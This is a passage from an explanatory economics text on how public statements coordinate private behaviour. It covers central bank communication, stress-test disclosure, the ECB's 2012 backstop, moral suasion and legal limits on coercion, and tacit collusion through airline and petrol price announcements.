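Many people took the model as an argument for central banks to say less. In 2006 Lars Svensson, an economist who had long advised central banks, replied that it mostly supports saying more. The product (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is at most 1/8, when *r* is 0.75. Greater public precision can therefore do harm only if each private estimate is more than eight times as precise as the public one. A central bank with hundreds of economists is unlikely to know so much less than a typical trader. In the model, a public estimate at least as precise as the private ones is also never worse than silence.

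In a reply written with Hui Tong, Morris and Shin argued that harm arises more easily if the errors in different estimates are related, whereas their original model assumed they were unrelated. The objection is reasonable, because traders and central banks read many of the same statistics. Still, given Svensson's figure, anyone who wants an authority to withhold a good forecast now has to explain why its audience is so well informed or why the errors are so closely related.

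The argument also depends on whether matching other people's actions has social value. Morris and Shin assumed it has none, because one trader's profit from predicting the market is another's loss. That seems reasonable for share prices, but not for a notice telling separated couples where to meet, since both partners gain by going to the same place, wherever it is. When people gain by coordinating like this, the weight they put on a public statement is mostly useful.

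Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann measured that weight in the laboratory. They gave participants public and private hints of equal precision and rewarded them for matching both the truth and one another. Participants relied more on the public hint than on the private one, but not as much as equilibrium predicts. Their choices were closer to level-2 reasoning, in which a player expects the others to try to match only the truth. With *r* at 0.75, such a player gives the public hint a weight of about 69%, against 80% in equilibrium.

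That difference changes the policy conclusion. If all the investors reasoned at level 2, the poor public estimate in the table (precision 1/8) would reduce the average squared error by about 6% instead of raising it by a third, and further precision would always help. Professional traders may reason further than students in a laboratory, so the danger could be greater in financial markets than in most other settings. For cases where people do overreact, Cornand and Heinemann have also proposed giving precise information to only part of the audience. Those who receive it can use it but can't count on everybody else having it.

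### How slight doubts can settle the outcome

The mining investors each chose a number and could be a little wrong, but in a currency crisis or a bank run, each person either pulls out their money or keeps it in, and the result may be disastrous. Economists study such choices with *global games*, models introduced by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in 1993 in which each actor has slightly different private information about conditions that affect everyone.

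Suppose two firms can invest in a joint project, and θ is the strength of the market. A firm gets θ if both invest, θ − 1 if it invests alone, and 0 if it stays out. The firms' choices are *strategic complements*, which means that an actor wants to do more of something when others do more of it. If both firms know that θ is, say, 0.6, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does.

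Now suppose each firm measures θ privately, with a small error. A firm with a reading well above 1 will invest whatever the other does. A firm with a reading slightly below 1 knows that the other may well have a reading above 1, so it invests too, which in turn encourages firms with slightly lower readings to invest. The same reasoning runs upwards from readings below 0, where a firm always stays out, and the two processes meet at 0.5. A firm with exactly that reading thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it, so its expected payoff from investing is θ − 1/2, which is zero. Firms therefore invest if their readings are above 0.5 and stay out if they are below. With a small private measurement error, only the risk-dominant one of the two equilibria remains.

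A public statement can make both outcomes possible again. If an official announces that θ is between 0.3 and 0.7, everybody knows that nobody has a reason to invest alone, or to stay out if the other player invests, so neither process can start.

Galvão and Shalders (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication*, apply this reasoning to a central bank that defends a fixed exchange rate. When the economy is very weak, the bank gives up the rate anyway, and when it is very strong, an attack doesn't pay even if it succeeds. In between, an attack pays only if enough speculators join. The bank can sort the possible states of the economy into any number of grades and announce which one applies. Assuming that the bank plans for the equilibrium that is worst for it, Galvão and Shalders find that it never needs more than two grades. It should group the very strong states with as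 many middling ones as it can without making an attack possible. If it revealed the exact state, speculators could attack successfully in every state except the very strong ones.

### A stress test with two results

Bank supervisors face a similar choice when they run a *stress test*, which estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Suppose a supervisor examines 100 banks. Thirty will survive even if every investor withdraws, 40 will survive only if their investors stay, and 30 will fail regardless. An investor gains 4 by staying with a bank that survives and loses 6 by staying with one that fails, so she will stay only if she thinks the bank has at least a 60% chance of surviving.

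If the supervisor publishes everything, investors will know which 40 banks depend on them. They may stay, but if each expects the others to leave, the sensible choice is to leave too.

If the supervisor passes all 70 banks that could survive, an investor who fears a general withdrawal will think that a passing bank has only a 30/70, or 43%, chance of surviving. A run is still possible, and it could now bring down any of the 40 passing banks that can't withstand one.

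But suppose the supervisor passes the 30 strong banks and only 18 of the 40 that depend on their investors. Even if everyone else leaves, a nervous investor expects a passing bank to have at least a 30/48, or 62.5%, chance of surviving. She stays, the others reason the same way, and all 48 banks survive. The other 22 banks that depend on their investors fail the test and may face a run, as they might have under full disclosure. The supervisor hasn't deceived anyone, because investors know the rule and know that some passing banks are weaker than others.

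Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, reached this conclusion in a more general model, where the sender judges each disclosure policy by the worst way rational investors could respond to it. They proved that such a sender loses nothing by choosing a policy that leads everyone to take the same action. When a bank passes, each investor can predict that the others will stay, but should not be able to tell exactly why. The supervisor can save more banks if investors are unsure whether the others think the bank is invulnerable or are counting on each other to stay.

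Investors' private information helps the supervisor here, because some may already have good news about a bank, and a pass will persuade them to stay whatever the others do. More doubtful investors can work this out and count on them to stay. In the simple example, everyone had to be convinced by the strong banks alone, but when opinions vary, a supervisor can sometimes start by persuading the optimists.

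Inostroza and Pavan found that two grades are enough if an announcement can never make a pessimistic investor more optimistic than an optimistic one, but otherwise more detail can help. In one example where this condition fails, an investor needs to be just over 50% sure that a bank will survive to keep money in it. If the supervisor simply passes every bank that could survive, investors are exactly 50% sure that a passing bank could withstand a full withdrawal, so a run is possible. The supervisor therefore also announces whether the bank's strength is close to or far from the level needed to withstand a full withdrawal.

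If it is far, investors with good private news become 53% sure that the bank could survive alone, so they stay. Knowing this, the others become 73% sure that the bank will survive, and they stay too. If it is close, the investors with bad private news are the first to stay, and the others follow. In this example, the extra grade saves every bank that could survive, which no pass-or-fail test could do.

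In the model, it is sometimes best to pass a weaker bank and fail a stronger one, because this makes it harder for investors to work out how strong the passing banks are. Inostroza and Pavan also show the conditions under which a single pass mark is best, which are more likely to hold when the supervisor cares much more about saving strong banks than weak ones. In practice, a supervisor would struggle to explain to shareholders why their bank had failed the test when a weaker rival had passed.

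All these policies require the sender to choose the rule before seeing the results and then keep to it. Once the supervisor has examined the 100 banks, it will want to pass the other 22 middling banks as well, because a pass would save them if investors believed it. But if investors suspect it has done so, their confidence in any passing bank falls from 62.5% to 43%, and all 40 middling banks are exposed to a run. Galvão and Shalders found a similar problem for a central bank that cannot commit itself. If speculators are pessimistic enough about anything it leaves out, the central bank has to reveal the exact state of the economy, which exposes it to attack when that state is middling.

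## Making an authority's words credible

A supervisor who announces a strict pass mark and later relaxes it will soon lose investors' trust. Officials who can offer only an opinion have a more basic problem, because it isn't obvious why anyone should act on it. When banks cut their dividends after a supervisor's speech, each may have done so because it expected its rivals to, or because it feared the supervisor would otherwise reject its pending merger plans.

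### Telling expectations from fear

One test is to look at firms the official has no power over. Suppose 80% of the supervised banks cut their dividends after the speech, and so do 50% of similar lenders under a different supervisor. In an ordinary year, 20% of either group would have cut. The speech then changed the behaviour of 60% of the supervised banks and 30% of the other lenders. The simplest reading is that fear of the official accounts for about half the effect on the supervised banks.

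That reading could be wrong in either direction. If lenders dislike paying out more than their rivals, the outsiders may have cut payouts only because the frightened banks did, in which case fear caused both cuts. But if the supervisor knows more about its own banks than about other lenders, those banks may have had better reason to believe the speech.

The other test is whether the effect survives when the official loses the power. If parliament gives merger decisions to another agency and dividends rise again the next year, the banks had probably complied out of fear. If dividends stay low, the official no longer needs the power, but may still have needed it at first. As Rasmusen said of repealed fines, a practice that began under threat can continue because everyone expects it to.

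A backstop can also be an offer of help. The best-known success of this kind is a 2012 statement by the head of a central bank.

### A run on a government

In the summer of 2012, many investors doubted that Spain and Italy would repay their debts in full, and those doubts made repayment harder. Suppose a government needs to borrow €100 billion for a year to pay off old bonds. There is a 90% chance of a good year, when it can repay up to €120 billion, and a 10% chance of a bad year, when it can repay up to €105 billion. If it owes more than it can repay, it defaults and its lenders recover only €60 billion. Lenders can earn 2% elsewhere and care only about their average return.

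If lenders expect to be safe, they lend at 2%. The government then owes €102 billion, which it can repay even in a bad year, so the lenders are right. But if they expect a default in a bad year, they demand a repayment of *X* billion euros, where 0.9*X* + 0.1 × 60 = 102. *X* is then about 106.7, which means an interest rate of 6.7%. The government can't repay that much in a bad year, so the pessimistic lenders are right too.

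The country is the same in both cases. A small lender who knows this still can't restore the lower rate alone, because one low-interest loan hardly changes what the government owes.

Suppose, by contrast, that a central bank that can create the currency promises to lend the government whatever it needs at 4%. The government will then never owe more than €104 billion, so it can always repay. Private lenders can work this out, so they will lend at 2% and the central bank won't have to lend anything.

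But if the government could repay only €95 billion in a bad year, it would default in that year even at 2%. The 6.7% rate would then fairly compensate lenders for the risk. A central bank that lent €100 billion at 4% would get back €99.6 billion on average (0.9 × 104 + 0.1 × 60). Whether a backstop ends a panic or subsidises an insolvent borrower depends on how much the government can repay in a bad year, which nobody can observe directly.

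In 2012, investors also worried that a country might leave the euro and repay them in a weaker new currency. Economists call this *redenomination risk*. The worry can reinforce itself in the same way, because it raises interest rates, and higher rates make leaving more tempting.

### "Whatever it takes"

In the last week of July 2012, Spain paid 7.6% on ten-year bonds, which EUobserver reported as a record for the euro area. On 26 July, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told investors in London that, within its mandate, the ECB was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and that this would be enough (Draghi, 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*).

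Draghi then explained why the bank might be allowed to act. Investors had reason to doubt that it could, because the European treaties forbid it to finance governments directly. He argued that part of the interest governments were paying reflected fear about the currency, and that the bank's mandate covered such premiums if they stopped its interest-rate decisions from working properly.

The speech gave no amount, date or method. On 2 August the ECB said that it might buy bonds, and on 6 September it published the terms of a programme called *Outright Monetary Transactions*, or OMT. A country would have to apply and accept conditions on its budget. The ECB would then buy the country's existing bonds from investors, concentrating on those with up to three years left to run. It set no advance limit on purchases, so speculators could not expect to exhaust its funds by selling. It also agreed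 to rank equally with other bondholders if a country defaulted, because repaying the ECB first would have left less for them.

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, estimated how much each announcement moved bond yields (the interest rates implied by bond prices). They measured the change on the day of the announcement and the day after, and allowed for surprises in 151 kinds of economic news. The results for two-year bonds, in hundredths of a percentage point, were as follows:

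| Announcement | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July, Draghi's speech | −88 | −99 |
| 2 August, the ECB may buy bonds | −69 | −88 |
| 6 September, terms of the programme | −17 | −21 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | −175 | −209 |

About half the fall in Italian and Spanish yields came with the speech, six weeks before the terms existed. Yields on German and French two-year bonds hardly moved. The effect did not fade over the next few days. When Altavilla and colleagues put the lower yields into a model of the four economies, output after three years was about 1.5% higher in Italy and 2% higher in Spain. In the model, there was roughly an 80% chance that the effect on output was positive, so these estimates are much less certain than the fall in yields.

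Under an earlier programme, which began in 2010, the ECB bought government bonds without saying how many it would buy, and its holdings peaked at €219.5 billion. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2017), in *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, found that its announcements also cut Italian and Spanish yields by around two percentage points. But the two countries' two-year yields peaked at about 7% in the autumn of 2011, after the ECB had started buying their bonds. The unlimited promise had an effect of similar size on the days they studied, although the ECB bought no bonds under it.

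### What the investors believed

A fall in yields doesn't show which belief changed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to identify it by comparing bonds exposed to different risks. A government can pass a law converting its domestic euro bonds into a new currency, but it can't do this to dollar bonds issued under foreign law. The yield on the dollar bonds therefore reflects mainly the risk of default. A change of currency would also affect local companies' domestic bonds, so bonds from a company fairly unlikely to default help measure redenomination risk. The rest of the yield on the government's euro bonds reflects conditions specific to that market, including who can hold the bonds and whether investors expect the ECB to buy them.

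Averaged over Italy, Spain and Portugal, and over both bond-buying programmes, the fall in yields divided as follows:

- 37% came from a lower risk of default.
- 13% came from a lower risk of redenomination.
- 50% came from conditions in the market for these particular bonds.

The small share attributed to redenomination risk is awkward for the ECB, which had presented OMT mainly as a way to reduce that risk. For Italy, the estimated share was zero. The fall in default risk fits a self-fulfilling run, but it also fits a less flattering explanation, that investors expected taxpayers in richer countries to cover the losses. The method can't separate the two, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues think default fears probably had both self-fulfilling and other causes.

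The dollar bonds also provide a version of the first test, since they became safer even though the ECB had not offered to buy them under OMT. The offer may still have been the reason, because a government that can refinance its euro debt is less likely to default on its dollar debt.

In February 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that OMT, the ECB's bond-buying backstop, probably exceeded the bank's powers. It referred the question to the European Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in 2015. The German ruling came close to testing whether markets would stay calm without the backstop, and Italian and Spanish yields barely reacted. Perhaps the calm no longer depended on OMT, or perhaps investors correctly guessed how the European court would rule.

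The ECB has apparently never needed to use OMT, which a text it published in December 2025 describes as never triggered (European Central Bank, 2025). The text also criticises the conditions for using a newer backstop, the 2022 Transmission Protection Instrument, as still vague. An ECB statement from July 2026, republished by Mondo Visione, still lists that instrument as available.

Draghi's sentence was a public signal that changed behaviour without a formal rule, but it's unclear whether it would have worked without a backstop. European heads of government had been promising to save the euro for two years, but none of them could create euros. Other officials who hope to copy his success need a comparable power and an audience that believes they are allowed to use it.

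### Steel prices in 1962

Governments more often have to influence firms that would rather do something else. Economists call this moral suasion, and American journalists call it jawboning.

In January 1962, President Kennedy's economic advisers published "guideposts" for wages and prices, which had no legal force. Under the guideposts, wages in each industry should rise as fast as productivity in the whole economy. If both rose by 3%, the labour cost of an average product would stay the same, and so could its price. An industry whose productivity grew faster should cut its prices, and one whose productivity grew more slowly could raise them.

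That spring the steelworkers' union accepted a modest contract, worth about 2.5%, after the administration had urged restraint. On 10 April the chairman of U.S. Steel, the largest producer, told Kennedy that the company was raising its prices by $6 a ton, about 3.5%. Bethlehem Steel and several others followed the next day. Kennedy denounced them at a press conference. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, FBI agents woke reporters at night to ask about a Bethlehem executive's remarks, and the Pentagon began moving orders to companies that had not raised prices. On 13 April, Inland Steel announced it would not raise its prices. Bethlehem and then U.S. Steel withdrew their increases the same day.

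Kennedy's words were only part of what made the steel companies back down. The companies also had a coordination problem of their own, which helped him. U.S. Steel's price increase could last only if its rivals matched it, since customers could buy from any company that didn't. Kennedy therefore had to persuade only enough companies to make the others fear losing orders. The result didn't last very long. In April 1963 the companies raised prices on selected products, and Kennedy let them.

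The wage guideposts lasted until 1966. The advisers had by then set the guidepost at 3.2% a year, but consumer prices were rising by about 3%, so a union that complied would have gained almost nothing in real terms. That August the airline mechanics won a settlement of nearly 5% after a strike, and in January 1967 the advisers stopped publishing a figure. Economists disagreed about how much the guideposts had achieved. George Perry found that wages had grown more slowly than past experience predicted, especially in "visible" industries that attracted official attention. His critics replied that this result depended heavily on his choice of equation.

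### A meeting in New York

In 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York influenced a group of banks without openly threatening them. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that began the year with about $4.7 billion of its own money, had lost most of it by September. It owed far more to large banks and brokers. If the fund collapsed, each of them would try to sell its assets before the others did, and prices would fall for everyone.

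The New York Fed invited the creditors to a meeting at its offices. On 23 September, fourteen firms agreed to invest $3.625 billion for 90% of the fund. Eleven paid $300 million each, one paid $125 million and two paid $100 million each. The Fed contributed no money. The firms recovered their investment and had wound up the fund by early 2000.

The creditors partly needed assurance, because a creditor's $300 million would have been wasted if too few others paid. A meeting could provide that assurance, since everyone in the room could hear the others commit. But each creditor would also have preferred that the others rescue the fund without its money. Bear Stearns, which handled the fund's trades, refused to contribute and still benefited from the rescue.

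The Fed's president, William McDonough, told Congress that his officials had not pressed anybody to take part. The list of contributors partly supports him. The Fed did not supervise the investment banks Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, yet they paid as much as Chase and J.P. Morgan, which it did supervise. The investment banks did deal regularly with the Fed in the government bond market, so it had some influence over them. But their own exposure to the fund seems enough to explain why they paid. A public statement would probably have done harm by prompting the fund's smaller creditors to pull out.

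### Guidance in Japan

For much of the post-war period, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) told firms what it wanted through *administrative guidance*, which had no legal force. In 1952 it advised the large cotton spinners to cut production by 40%. They complied after MITI warned that any firm that refused might not get the foreign currency it needed to import raw cotton.

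In 1965 the ministry asked steelmakers to cut output by 10%. Sumitomo Metal Industries refused, arguing that the quotas took too little account of its exports. The ministry threatened to limit Sumitomo's coking coal imports to the amount its quota required, and the company gave way early the next year.

These cases, and what happened as Japan opened its economy, suggest that the firms were afraid of losing their supplies. After the government gave up its system for allocating foreign currency in 1964, the ministry found it harder to get its way. It wanted fewer car makers, but Honda had entered the market anyway, and in 1969 Mitsubishi arranged a partnership with Chrysler that upset the ministry's plans to merge Japanese producers.

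The legal scholar John Haley thought instead that the ministry relied on guidance because it was weak, and that it achieved high compliance by first negotiating with firms and then recommending what most of them already wanted. Production cuts fit this explanation fairly well. Firms with too much capacity would like everyone to produce less, but each would prefer not to cut its own output. In that case the ministry's threat mattered mainly for the one firm that refused to comply.

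### When moral suasion works, and who pays for it

In *Moral Suasion as an Instrument of Economic Policy* (1966), the economist J. T. Romans regarded moral suasion as an attempt to coerce. He expected it to work best on a few firms whose conduct was visible, when the public supported the aim. An official can telephone each of a dozen steel companies, which would be impossible with a million shopkeepers. Steelmakers also published their prices, so people quickly knew which companies had raised them. Public support makes a later penalty more plausible, because a legislature is more likely to punish companies that voters are already angry with.

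British banking long met the first condition. The encyclopedia article *Moral suasion* attributes the Bank of England's success partly to the small number of large banks it had to deal with. It distinguishes formal suasion, in which banks explicitly commit to avoiding certain activities without signing a contract, from informal suasion, which takes place in conversation. Outsiders can at least check the formal kind. The article also allows that banks may comply out of altruism as well as fear.

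Critics object that moral suasion penalises those who comply, whereas a formal limit would bind everyone. Suppose a central bank asks ten lenders to let their loans grow by no more than 5% this year. Nine comply, but the tenth increases its lending by 15% by taking the customers they turn away. The nine then have a reason to ignore the next request, and the most public-spirited of them will probably be the last to do so.

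How serious this is depends on what lenders prefer. If each would hold back as long as the others did, the central bank can protect those that hold back by publishing every lender's figures, so that each can see what the others are doing. If each would rather expand whatever the others do, publication only shows the lenders that held back what they have lost. The central bank then needs a penalty, and it would be more honest to ask the legislature for one.

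This kind of pressure can also seem unfair, whether or not the request succeeds. A company can appeal a fine in court, but U.S. Steel had broken no rule, so it had no charge to contest, and the officials who moved its orders elsewhere did not have to prove anything.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

American courts have dealt with this complaint mainly when officials used private firms to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but its notices mentioned that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer called afterwards to ask a distributor what it had done in response. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Rules in NRA v. Vullo* explains that an official can coerce without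 direct power to punish.

The leading modern case concerns Maria Vullo, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. According to Independent Women's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Government Officials Can't Coerce Businesses* (2024), she issued guidance in 2018 encouraging these firms to reconsider their links with gun-rights groups. Three insurers agreed in settlements to stop providing insurance programmes for National Rifle Association (NRA) members, and several firms ended their relationships with the NRA. The NRA also alleged that Vullo had privately offered to overlook other violations by Lloyd's of London if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

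In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A plaintiff has to describe conduct that someone could reasonably understand as a threat of official action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes this as the line between convincing and coercing. To draw it, the justices considered four factors that lower courts had used as a guide: the official's wording and tone, whether the official had regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the words referred to bad consequences for refusing.

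The second of these puts a regulator in a difficult position, because the power that makes firms listen also makes a court suspicious. Still, *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo* approves of the ruling partly because it leaves officials free to argue forcefully in public. Vullo's published guidance might have been easier to defend by itself. The alleged meeting with Lloyd's hurt her defense more, because it connected the request to an investigation she controlled.

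The Supreme Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, and perhaps no court will. According to the case history in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the federal appeals court in New York dismissed the suit in 2025 because Vullo had qualified immunity. This protects officials from paying damages, even if they broke the law, unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

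Plaintiffs also have to show that the pressure made a difference. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, four weeks after the Vullo ruling, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said that federal officials had pushed social media companies into removing their posts. The companies had their own reasons for moderating content and had begun doing so before many of their conversations with officials, so the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to the government. Researchers face the same problem when they try to determine why the banks cut their dividends.

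These rulings protect speech, so they would not have helped a steel company that wanted to raise its prices. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 set a broader limit. It makes guidance depend on a firm's voluntary cooperation and forbids officials from treating a firm worse for refusing. If that rule had applied in 1965, the ministry's threat to restrict Sumitomo's coal would presumably have been unlawful.

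## How rival firms coordinate through public announcements

In a market with few sellers, a company can hurt its rivals badly by cutting its own prices. It can therefore threaten rivals that won't charge more, even though it can't restrict their coal supplies or investigate them as an authority might. This threat helps explain how firms can fall into tacit collusion after just a remark to investors or a new price on a sign. Customers pay more as a result, but such collusion has produced some of the best field evidence that public signals can coordinate private actors without orders.

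### Why rivals might hold back

Suppose two ferry companies serve the same island and set their fares each month. Each earns 3 if both charge a high fare and 1 if both charge a low fare. If only one charges the low fare, it earns 5 and its rival earns nothing. In a single month this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would charge the low fare.

But the companies will compete again next month. Each could charge the high fare until the other undercuts it, then charge the low fare forever. Whether this plan pays depends on the *discount factor* δ, which is the value today of £1 earned next month. It is below 1 because companies prefer money sooner and the business may not last.

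1. If both keep to the plan, each earns 3 every month, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total.
2. A company that undercuts earns 5 this month and 1 in every later month, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Keeping to the plan is therefore at least as good if δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes the other company notices in time to respond the next month. If it takes two months to notice, the undercutter earns 5 twice and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ has to be at least 0.71. With a delay of four months, δ has to be at least 0.84, and with a delay of a year, at least 0.94.

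Repetition also gives announcements something to work on. Suppose δ is 0.75 and each company chooses between following the plan and always charging the low fare. Their total earnings are then:

| | Company 2: plan | Company 2: always low |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1: plan** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Company 1: always low** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

The companies are in an assurance game, like the stag hunt. Each should follow the plan if it is at least 20% sure that the other will, and a public statement might well make it that confident. But if undercutting takes two months to notice, a company needs to be 64% sure, and if it takes three, it should not follow the plan even if it is certain that the other will. The statement is also weak evidence by itself, because a company that plans to undercut still wants its rival to hold back and so has reason to make the same statement. Fares that everyone can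 check make undercutting quicker to notice, so they matter as much as the announcements.

Coordination is harder to sustain when there are more firms. Suppose *n* firms share the profit equally, a firm that cheats takes all of it for one period, and no firm earns anything afterwards. Coordination then lasts only if δ, the weight firms give next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/*n*. That is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten.

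### Leaders and followers

If both ferry companies charge the low fare, one has to raise it first, and it earns nothing until the other follows. Suppose the monthly discount factor δ is 0.9 and the leader will return to the low fare if its rival doesn't respond. If the rival decides within a month, leading is worthwhile when there is at least a 6% chance that it will follow. The chance has to be at least 26% if the rival takes four months to decide, and at least 66% if it takes eight.

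Harrington, in *Collusion in Plain Sight* (2022), explains how public announcements can help firms collude. He describes collusion as a price above the competitive level, supported by an understanding about rewards and punishments. Each firm can expect its rivals to keep their prices high if it goes along and to cut them if it doesn't. Cartels that meet in secret often add sales quotas, audits and compensation payments. Public announcements can't convey that much detail, but Harrington argues that rivals only have to understand that they should charge more or sell less, and that competition will resume if somebody refuses.

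In a public announcement, a firm may say how it will respond to its rivals, recommend how the industry should behave, or forecast how the industry will behave. Four cases illustrate the first, conditional kind of announcement, but only one of them clearly led to a change in prices.

In 2008 AirTran and Delta carried 92% of the traffic at Atlanta's airport, and neither charged passengers for their first checked bag. Delta told investors in July that it had no plans to start. In October an analyst asked AirTran's chief executive about a fee. He said AirTran had the software ready but didn't want to act alone and preferred to follow. Delta's staff had estimated a 50% chance that AirTran would match a fee, and on that basis they expected introducing one to lose Delta about $46 million. After AirTran's call a Delta executive raised the estimate to 90%, and the forecast turned slightly positive.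 Delta decided to introduce the fee four days after the call. On 5 November it announced a $15 charge, and a week later AirTran announced the same charge, starting on the same date.

Delta recorded in writing how the signal affected expectations, which most researchers have to infer. The courts still ruled for the airlines because they could not exclude the possibility that each had decided independently. Harrington, who has worked as an expert for plaintiffs in other collusion cases, disagrees with that conclusion.

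In the other three cases a firm offered to lead:

- Valassis and News America were the only suppliers of the discount booklets that come inside American newspapers. Valassis raised its price from $6 to $6.20 in June 2001, lost customers when News America didn't follow, and withdrew the increase the next February. By 2004 prices had fallen below $5. Its chief executive then told investors that Valassis would go back to $6 and stop trying to gain market share, but would resume its old strategy if News America kept pursuing its customers.
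- An executive of KPN, a Dutch mobile phone company, told a trade journal in 2009 that it would raise prices and was happy with its market share. It would make other plans if that share came under great pressure. Managers at T-Mobile discussed the interview, and one called it a dilemma, given their ambition to grow.
- The head of U-Haul, which had 54% of the American market for one-way truck rentals, told investors in 2008 that it was trying to act as a price leader. He had separately told his managers to let Budget, the next largest firm, know what they were doing.

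Harrington found no evidence that any of these three invitations worked. His cases come mostly from enforcement files and lawsuits, so they can't show how often such invitations succeed.

### Fares that were not yet on sale

Harrington does not cover announcements only about a firm's own plans, though he recognises that announcing prices in advance can also restrain competition. The best-known example, which the economist Severin Borenstein has written about, involved eight American airlines. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), the airlines found a way to propose higher fares without losing passengers while they waited for their rivals to respond.

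At least once every working day, the airlines sent their fare changes to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they jointly owned. The company passed them to all the airlines and to the reservation systems travel agents used. An airline could attach a *first ticket date*, when a fare was supposed to go on sale, or a *last ticket date*, when it was supposed to end. The airline did not have to keep to either date.

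The department alleged that fare increases typically went like this:

1. One airline posted higher fares on certain routes with a first ticket date in the future.
2. Airlines that agreed posted the same fares with the same date. Others posted different fares as a counterproposal.
3. If somebody held out, the rest postponed the date. They might also post cheap fares on routes that mattered to the airline holding out, and offer to remove them if it gave in.
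4. When all the significant airlines had posted the same increase and the same date, their fares went up together.

The airlines also used footnote codes to show which fares were linked. In April 1989, for example, American offered discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended them to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It then posted equally low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same code and the same date. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. Some passengers between Dallas and Chicago then paid up to $138 more for a return ticket.

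The codes helped because there were thousands of routes and fares changed constantly. Without the codes, other airlines might have mistaken American's punishment for an ordinary price cut and started cutting fares too.

There is fairly strong evidence that ticket dates weren't mainly meant to warn travellers about fare changes, which is the innocent explanation for them. The department replied to that explanation that the dates were wrong 54% of the time and that travel agents' screens didn't display the footnote codes.

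The government identified more than 50 agreements between 1988 and 1990, covering hundreds of pairs of cities. An economist working for it examined one agreement in 29 of the 400 markets it affected, and estimated that passengers had paid at least $11 million extra as a result. No court tested these claims, because the airlines settled without admitting anything. United and USAir agreed to terms in December 1992, and the other six airlines and the publishing company did so in March 1994.

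For ten years, the settlement barred the airlines from using first ticket dates and codes that linked fares. They could use last ticket dates mainly for publicly advertised sales or to match another airline's sale. They could still say in general terms that they expected fares to rise, and respond to one another's current fares. But an airline that wanted to lead an increase now had to put the higher fare on sale and risk losing passengers. These restrictions may not have been enough to stop the coordination, since the economist Amalia Miller found in 2010 that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement.

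### Thursdays in Perth

Since 2001, a state programme called Fuelwatch has required petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, to submit the next day's prices by 2 p.m. Each price applies for 24 hours from 6 a.m., so when BP set out to lead the market, it could not post a price without actually selling at it. The government publishes the new prices online the afternoon before so that drivers can shop around, but the retailers can read them too. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, used these records to study 1.6 million prices from 687 stations between 2001 and the start of 2015.

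Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles. They jumped by about 11 cents a litre, then fell by a cent or so a day as stations undercut one another, and jumped again when little profit was left. A station that raised its price first was more expensive than its rivals until they followed. Before April 2009, jumps could come on any day of the week, and a firm's average cycle could last from one to five weeks.

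BP had the most stations, about 22% of the total. It had already restarted the cycle twice, after a supermarket chain entered the market in 2004 and after the hurricanes of 2005 disrupted oil supplies. The crisis in crude oil prices stopped the cycle again in 2008. Byrne and de Roos describe what happened next:

- In April 2009 BP began raising all its prices on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays.
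- In August Caltex switched to Fridays, and the other firms went with it. BP kept to Wednesdays until November, which left its petrol 10–15% dearer than its rivals' for two days every week.
- In December BP gave up and joined the others on Fridays. With nobody leading, the cycle was unstable until February.
- In March 2010 BP skipped its Wednesday increase for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on the Thursday. The next week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all moved to Thursday, and BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with some of its stations.
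- About ten weeks later BP skipped a Wednesday again. Caltex raised its prices that Thursday, but Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday, so they evidently still needed a leader. BP resumed leading the following week.
- BP repeated the experiment five times in 2011 and 2012. Woolworths and Coles now moved on Thursday without waiting for it, and in August 2012 BP stopped leading on Wednesdays altogether.

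BP also made it cheaper to lead price increases. By January 2011 it was using only 12 to 16 stations to raise prices first each week. It began to vary which stations it used, perhaps so that none of them would get a reputation for high prices.

Over the same period, the firms adopted a second rule, which was to cut prices by exactly 2 cents a day between jumps. BP tried this for three months in 2009 and returned to it in March 2010. By April, 55% to 68% of the stations in each of the four largest chains were doing the same. Stations had a considerable incentive to cut by more. Research on another petrol market suggests that a station could raise its daily sales by about 20% by cutting its price by 1%.

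Under the two rules, prices now fell by 12 cents over the week and then jumped, whether or not there was still profit to compete away, so a higher price on Thursday meant a higher price every day. BP gradually raised its Wednesday margin from 14.2 cents a litre to 17 cents by July 2012. In at least 90% of weeks, each main rival's median Thursday price exactly matched what BP's leading stations had charged on Wednesday.

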